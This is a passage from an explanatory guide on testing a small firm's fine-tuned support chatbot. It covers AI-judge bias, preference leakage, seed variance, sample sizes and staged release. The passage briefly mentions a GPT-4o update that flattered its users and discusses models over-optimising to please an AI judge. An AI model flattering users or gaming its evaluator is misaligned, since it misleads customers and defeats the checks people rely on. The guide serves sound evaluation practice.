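The firm's 300 staff replies are still useful here after SFT. The firm should include them in every later round, along with some new replies written by people.

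### Whose values the judge applies

For some pairs, reasonable people would disagree about which draft is better. Suppose a customer asks to return a kettle on day 16 because the delivery was late. One draft politely refuses, and the other offers to ask a manager for an exception. If the firm's criteria don't cover this, the judge still picks a draft, and its choice depends on how its developer trained it. DPO then turns that choice into the chatbot's usual behaviour.

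The firm may never notice, because the label looks like any other. Asking the judge to explain its choice helps a little, but the firm can't inspect the training that produced the judge. If the firm downloads a smaller judge trained on another model's labels, it takes on the choices of both models' developers. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges trained on GPT-4's labels also inherited GPT-4's preference for its own answers.

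More labels can't settle these cases. Ferrara and colleagues prove that when all annotators favour a trait, their votes can't show whether the trait makes answers better or the annotators are biased, because both explanations predict the same votes. Someone has to decide how often the trained model should show the trait, and the researchers call this a normative decision. Their method lets a team set a target, and they used it to bring a model that favoured certain names back to an even balance.

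Human labels also reflect someone's values. Crowd workers who have never dealt with an angry customer may be more or less generous with refunds than the owner would be. But the firm can ask its own support agents why they chose a reply, and overrule them.

Disagreements between judges can reveal contested cases as well as gaps in the criteria. The owner could spend about $20 of staff time deciding 30 pairs on which two judges from different developers disagree, then add the decisions to the criteria as plain rules, such as "never promise an exception, but offer to ask". The owner should also read a few unanimous cases on refunds and complaints. The firm should record which version of the judge it used, since a later version may give different verdicts on the same cases.

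### One small run or repeated rounds

No experiment compares all of these risks directly. For an off-the-shelf judge with written criteria, a reasonable ranking, from most to least serious, is:

| Rank | One DPO run on up to 2,000 pairs | Repeated rounds with the same judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The judge's taste for length, format or tone | Over-optimisation |
| 2 | Its choices in contested cases | The judge's taste, which builds up |
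| 3 | Over-optimisation | Loss of variety |
| 4 | Loss of variety | Its choices in contested cases |
| 5 | Hidden traits | Hidden traits |

For a single run, the judge's taste is the first concern because it affects the labels from the first pair. Over-optimisation builds up over time, so it matters much more when the model keeps writing new answers for the same judge.

Writing long answers is the clearest example of a habit that builds up over rounds of training. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) explains that when long answers win in one round of DPO, the model writes longer answers in the next. Subtracting a length penalty from each answer's score cut the average length gap between chosen and rejected answers by 98%.

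Hidden traits stay last because the evidence that they build up over repeated rounds is mixed. In Magistrali and colleagues' experiment, a second round strengthened the trait under SFT but weakened it under DPO, and an ordinary judge hardly passed the trait on.

If the firm does run a second round, it should first spend $67 to check the judge against support staff's labels on about 100 pairs of the new chatbot's drafts. The judge's choices may have matched the staff's on the old chatbot's replies, but the new chatbot has learned to write replies the judge picks, so the judge will be wrong about its drafts more often.

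## Testing a small training run

Suppose the appliance firm compares its new chatbot with the old one on 50 customer questions. A support agent, who can't see which chatbot wrote which reply, prefers the new one 30 times. If the two chatbots were equally good, the new one would still win at least 30 comparisons about one time in ten, so this 60% win rate is only weak evidence that it is better.

### How many comparisons a test needs

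If the observed win rate is *p* and the number of comparisons is *n*, the 95% range for the true win rate is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For 30 wins out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 46% to 74%, so the training may have made the chatbot slightly worse or much better. For 180 wins out of 300, it runs from 54% to 66%.

It is better to do this calculation before the test, starting from the smallest improvement worth detecting. If the true win rate is *p*, the number of comparisons that gives an 80% chance of ruling out 50% is

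n = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Cost at $0.67 each |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | $31 |
| 60% | 194 | $130 |
| 55% | about 780 | $523 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | $3,283 |

Detecting an improvement half as large costs roughly four times as much. The firm can afford to detect a 60% win rate, but detecting a 55% one would take half its budget.

The table assumes that the agent judges carefully. If a quarter of the verdicts are wrong at random, the firm needs about four times as many comparisons, just as it does with training labels. The questions also have to differ, because the firm learns little more from 50 versions of "can I return my kettle?" than from one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all the paraphrases of a question as one unit for this reason.

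Some tests mark each reply right or wrong instead of comparing two. Both chatbots should then answer the same questions, and the analysis should compare their results question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Suppose the old chatbot gets 150 of 200 policy questions right and the new one gets 162. If the firm treats these as separate results, the 6-point gain has a margin of error of 8 points. If both chatbots were right on 146 questions, only the old one on 4, and only the new one on 16, a question-by-question comparison reduces the margin to 4.3 points, because the chatbots differed on only 20 questions.

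Asking each question several times and averaging the scores helps too, because a chatbot's answers vary. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this cut the standard error of a paired comparison on a 164-question test from about 4 points to 1 or 2. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does the paired calculations.

### Identical runs with different results

A random seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the LoRA weights. Changing the seed can affect the result more than changing the method does.

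In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used LoRA to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the seed scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They had already drawn five conclusions from differences smaller than the gap between these runs, and had to drop them. In the lowest-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so formatting may explain much of the lower score. The length of the model's reasoning barely changed.

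The standard deviation across the three runs was 4.4 points. The team calculated that, with this much noise, reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference between two methods would take about 11 runs of each, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40 of each. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, and the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

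That experiment used 59,107 examples. Results on small datasets tend to vary more between seeds, though not always. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the standard deviation across five seeds was about 4.3 points on RTE, a small dataset, and 0.3 on QQP, a much larger one. Wrong labels can make the spread extreme. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes Llama 2 models trained with 40% of the labels flipped. With different seeds, one run showed no damage, another lost 11%, and a third collapsed.

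Preference training also varies between runs, and an overall score can hide how much. In *CaveBench* (2026), two KTO runs on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, but 35.0% and 41.5% on one group of 200 questions. They tied on another group. Fixing the seed doesn't necessarily remove this variation. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports that runs with the same seed varied as much as runs with different seeds, because the GPU's calculations weren't exactly repeatable.

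The firm can ignore variation between seeds if it only wants to know whether its new chatbot beats the old one, because it can test the exact weights it plans to release. But one run of each method isn't enough to tell whether adding DPO beats SFT alone. With a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds, the gap between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, even with an unlimited number of test questions. Training three seeds for each method would cost only about $1.20. The firm could then make 100 comparisons with each seed's model instead of 300 with one.

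### Picking the best of many runs

Because small training runs are cheap, the firm may train several chatbots and choose the one with the highest win rate, but that win rate will tend to be too high. Suppose the firm trains ten chatbots, each only as good as the old one, and tests each against the old one on 100 comparisons. Each win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the highest of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, so the top chatbot would score about 57.7% on average by luck alone. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) points out that the inflation is smaller if all ten answer the same questions, because an easy set of questions helps every candidate equally.

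Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect of choosing among saved versions of a model in 75 SFT runs on maths and commonsense questions. They picked the version of each model that scored best on half of the test questions. It beat the last version by 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 on the other half. The version with the lowest held-out loss scored 0.76 points below the last one. The last version is therefore a reasonable default for a short SFT run. DPO runs can get worse partway through, so saved versions are still worth having there.

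Automatic loops that keep whichever candidate scores best are especially prone to overstating their gains. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compared loops that chose between candidates using 16 questions with loops that used 256. On bank customers' queries, using 256 questions reduced the overstatement by 12.5 points, although the final systems weren't clearly better.

The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and test it once on another. If the firm changes the settings because of a disappointing result, it needs a third set. A firm whose customers start 200 new chats a day can easily collect the extra questions.

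### When the judge helped make the training data

A test on fresh questions can still be circular. If the same AI judge labels the firm's training pairs and scores the test, it will probably prefer the new chatbot's answers, whether or not customers would.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a version of this problem. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then ran SFT on a base model with each set of answers, producing three students that differed only in their teacher. Each teacher then judged the students against one another on two chat tests.

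On one test, GPT-4o preferred its own student to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons, while Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in 36.8%. Changing the judge therefore moved the win rate by 18 points. The average of the two rates is 45.95%, and the 55.1% from GPT-4o is 19.9% above that average. The same calculation for Gemini's student (63.2% from Gemini, 44.9% from GPT-4o) gives 16.9%. The preference leakage score is the average of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%.

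The closer the link between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers, the higher the score:

| Who wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A student trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model in the judge's series, such as GPT-4o with GPT-4 Turbo judging | 8.9% |
| A model from a later series by the same developer, such as GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 Turbo judging | 2.8% |

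These scores are for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The effect was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. It was much weaker, at 5.2%, when the teachers only labelled preference pairs for DPO, which is closer to what the firm would do. Mixing in other data reduced the effect proportionally, with no safe threshold.

The score shows that two judges each favour their own students more than the other judge does, but not which judge is wrong. Li and colleagues therefore had three people compare answers to 100 of the questions. Relative to these human judgements, Gemini was the most biased towards its own students and Llama the least.

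Much of the effect seems to come from style. The judges couldn't reliably pick out their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which student wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test, telling the judge to be impartial did not help.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias between families even without any shared training data. Judges from four families of open-weight models compared answers by models from the same four families, but never judged their own answers. On average, a model got 6.7 points more support from the judge in its own family than from the other judges. The lift ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and it remained after controlling for human verdicts on the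 same answers. Swapping the order of the answers also flipped 55% of the judges' verdicts.

A lift of 6.7 points would raise the win rate of a run that improved nothing from 50% to 56.7%, enough to pass a test with 300 comparisons. The distortion is smaller for the firm if both its chatbots come from the same model, because the judge's bias toward that model family should then mostly cancel out, although a bias toward the new training data would not.

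### Whether judges prefer their own text

A model judging its own answers is the most direct form of circular testing. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes 2024 experiments by Panickssery and colleagues in which leading models could recognise their own text and favoured it. Models that were better at recognising their own text showed a stronger bias, and fine-tuning increased both the recognition and the bias.

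A strong model that prefers its own answers may be right to do so, so later studies looked only at cases where the judge's answer was worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even this overstates the bias, because a model that gets a question wrong is likely to be a poor judge of answers to it, whoever wrote them. The researchers replaced the judge's bad answer with a bad answer from another model and checked whether the judge still voted for it.

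Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the judge models' apparent self-preference went beyond their tendency to favour other models' worse answers. On general chat questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own worse answer a 37.6% chance of winning, only 4.9 points more than it gave another model's worse answer. On news summaries, GPT-4 favoured other models' bad answers more than its own. But some large models kept a clear bias towards their own answers, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had a 23-point bias on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

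*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that AI judges share a preference for model-written text, and did not detect a preference for text from their own model. If that is right, switching judges won't remove the bias when one of the replies comes from a person. The bias could also lower the firm's chatbot's scores after training, because any AI judge may mark it down for having learned to sound like the support staff.

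It is still worth choosing a test judge whose developer made neither the chatbot nor the judge that labelled the training pairs, since this costs nothing extra. *CoEval* (2026) automates the first half of this rule by dropping any judge from the same company as the model under test. The separation is never complete. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses different judges for training and testing, but acknowledges that both probably learned from much the same web text. Such judges may both favour long answers or miss the same fixes that customers asked for, so some human labels are necessary.

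### Correcting a judge with human labels

If people label a sample of the same pairs, the firm can estimate how often the judge is wrong and adjust its win rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula:

corrected win rate = (p + b − 1) ÷ (a + b − 1)

Here *p* is the win rate according to the judge. The judge agrees with people on a share *a* of the pairs where people prefer the new chatbot, and on a share *b* of the pairs where they prefer the old one.

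Suppose the judge compares 1,000 pairs and gives the new chatbot a win rate of 62%. Support staff label 200 more pairs, and prefer each chatbot in half of them. The judge agrees with them on 90 of the 100 pairs where they chose the new chatbot, but only 70 of the 100 where they chose the old one. The corrected win rate is

(0.62 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.32 ÷ 0.60 = 53%

Most of the apparent improvement came from the judge's bias. The 95% range, which also accounts for uncertainty in *a* and *b*, is 43% to 64%.

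That range is wider than the one from the 200 staff labels alone, about 7 points either side, so adding the 1,000 AI comparisons has made the estimate worse. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge that is equally accurate in both directions has to agree with people on at least 85% of pairs before the corrected result can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots, was good enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier test. The judge in the dollar-matched study of human and synthetic data agreed with people on 66 to 78% of pairs.

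Other ways of combining the labels have the same limit. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that fully correcting a weak judge gave estimates up to 1.8 times as variable as human labels alone, and that a more careful weighting gained at most 4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the judge's error rates can also differ from one chatbot to another. Labels on the old chatbot's drafts therefore can't be reused to correct a test of the new one.

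The firm should therefore use the human comparisons as its test. The AI judge is useful for narrowing ten candidates to one, where a mistake matters less.

### Checks that need no judge

A short program can check whether a reply gives the right returns period, stops mid-sentence, offers a discount or runs too long. Checking every training run this way takes very little compute, and would have immediately revealed the missing answer lines in the Greek experiment.

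If a program checks 300 replies about the returns period and finds no errors, the chatbot's true error rate could still be as high as 1% (3 ÷ 300). At that rate, if 40 customers a day asked about returns, the chatbot would tell one of them the wrong period every few days.

The firm also has to show that training didn't do much harm to abilities it wasn't meant to change, such as sending a chat to the right department. A small test can miss a large loss, so finding no significant difference isn't enough. The firm has to decide in advance how large a loss it would accept, then check that the confidence interval rules out a larger one.

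Suppose the old chatbot sorts 180 of 200 chats correctly and the new one sorts 178. Only the old one is right on 6 chats, and only the new one is right on 4. The change in accuracy is −1 percentage point, with a range from about −4 to +2. The new chatbot passes if the firm can accept a loss of 5 points, but not if its limit is 3.

A lower score after training may reflect a change in how a model formats its answers rather than a loss of ability. In the Greek experiment, all 12 trained models scored lower on commonsense questions, by 3 points. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked the same questions in a stricter answer format, the models scored 1.7 points higher than before training.

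### A staged release

Real customers ask things that no test set covers, so the firm should first send a tenth of its chats, or 20 a day, to the new chatbot. After five days, a support agent can read all 100 for $67. If a problem affects 3% of chats, there is a 95% chance that it appears at least once in that sample. The agent should look for anything that feels wrong, even if the chatbot has scored well, because an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter its users did well in a small user trial.

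Measuring the benefit takes much longer. Suppose a fifth of chats fail and go to a support agent. If each chatbot handles half the customers, the firm needs about 1,800 chats, or nine days, to detect a fall from 20% to 15%. Detecting a fall to 19% would take about 49,000 chats, or eight months. That one-point improvement would recover a $2,000 training cost in 200 days, before the firm could show that the training worked.

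### The least the firm should do

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Write a program that checks policy facts, unfinished replies and sorting by department, and run it on both chatbots | $40 for an hour's work |
| Have an AI judge compare each of ten candidates with the old chatbot on 100 questions, in both orders, and keep the best | about $10 |
| Have support agents compare the winner with the old chatbot on 200 new questions, without knowing which is which | $134 |
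| Release the winner to a tenth of customers and read 100 chats | $67 |
| Total | $251 |

This is $50 more than the $201 the firm set aside for testing, and the firm can cover the difference with the money it held back. If the firm has only one candidate, it can skip the second step.

The agents who wrote the 300 training replies should not also make the 200 comparisons. They might prefer the new chatbot because it sounds like them, which would be a human version of preference leakage.

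The firm should set its decision rule before it sees any results. If the new chatbot wins at least 115 of the 200 comparisons and passes the program's checks, it goes on to the staged release. A chatbot with a true win rate of 60% has about a four in five chance of reaching 115. If the new chatbot wins 85 or fewer, the training has made the replies worse. A result between 86 and 114 doesn't settle which chatbot is better, and the firm should then keep the old one unless the new one is cheaper to run.
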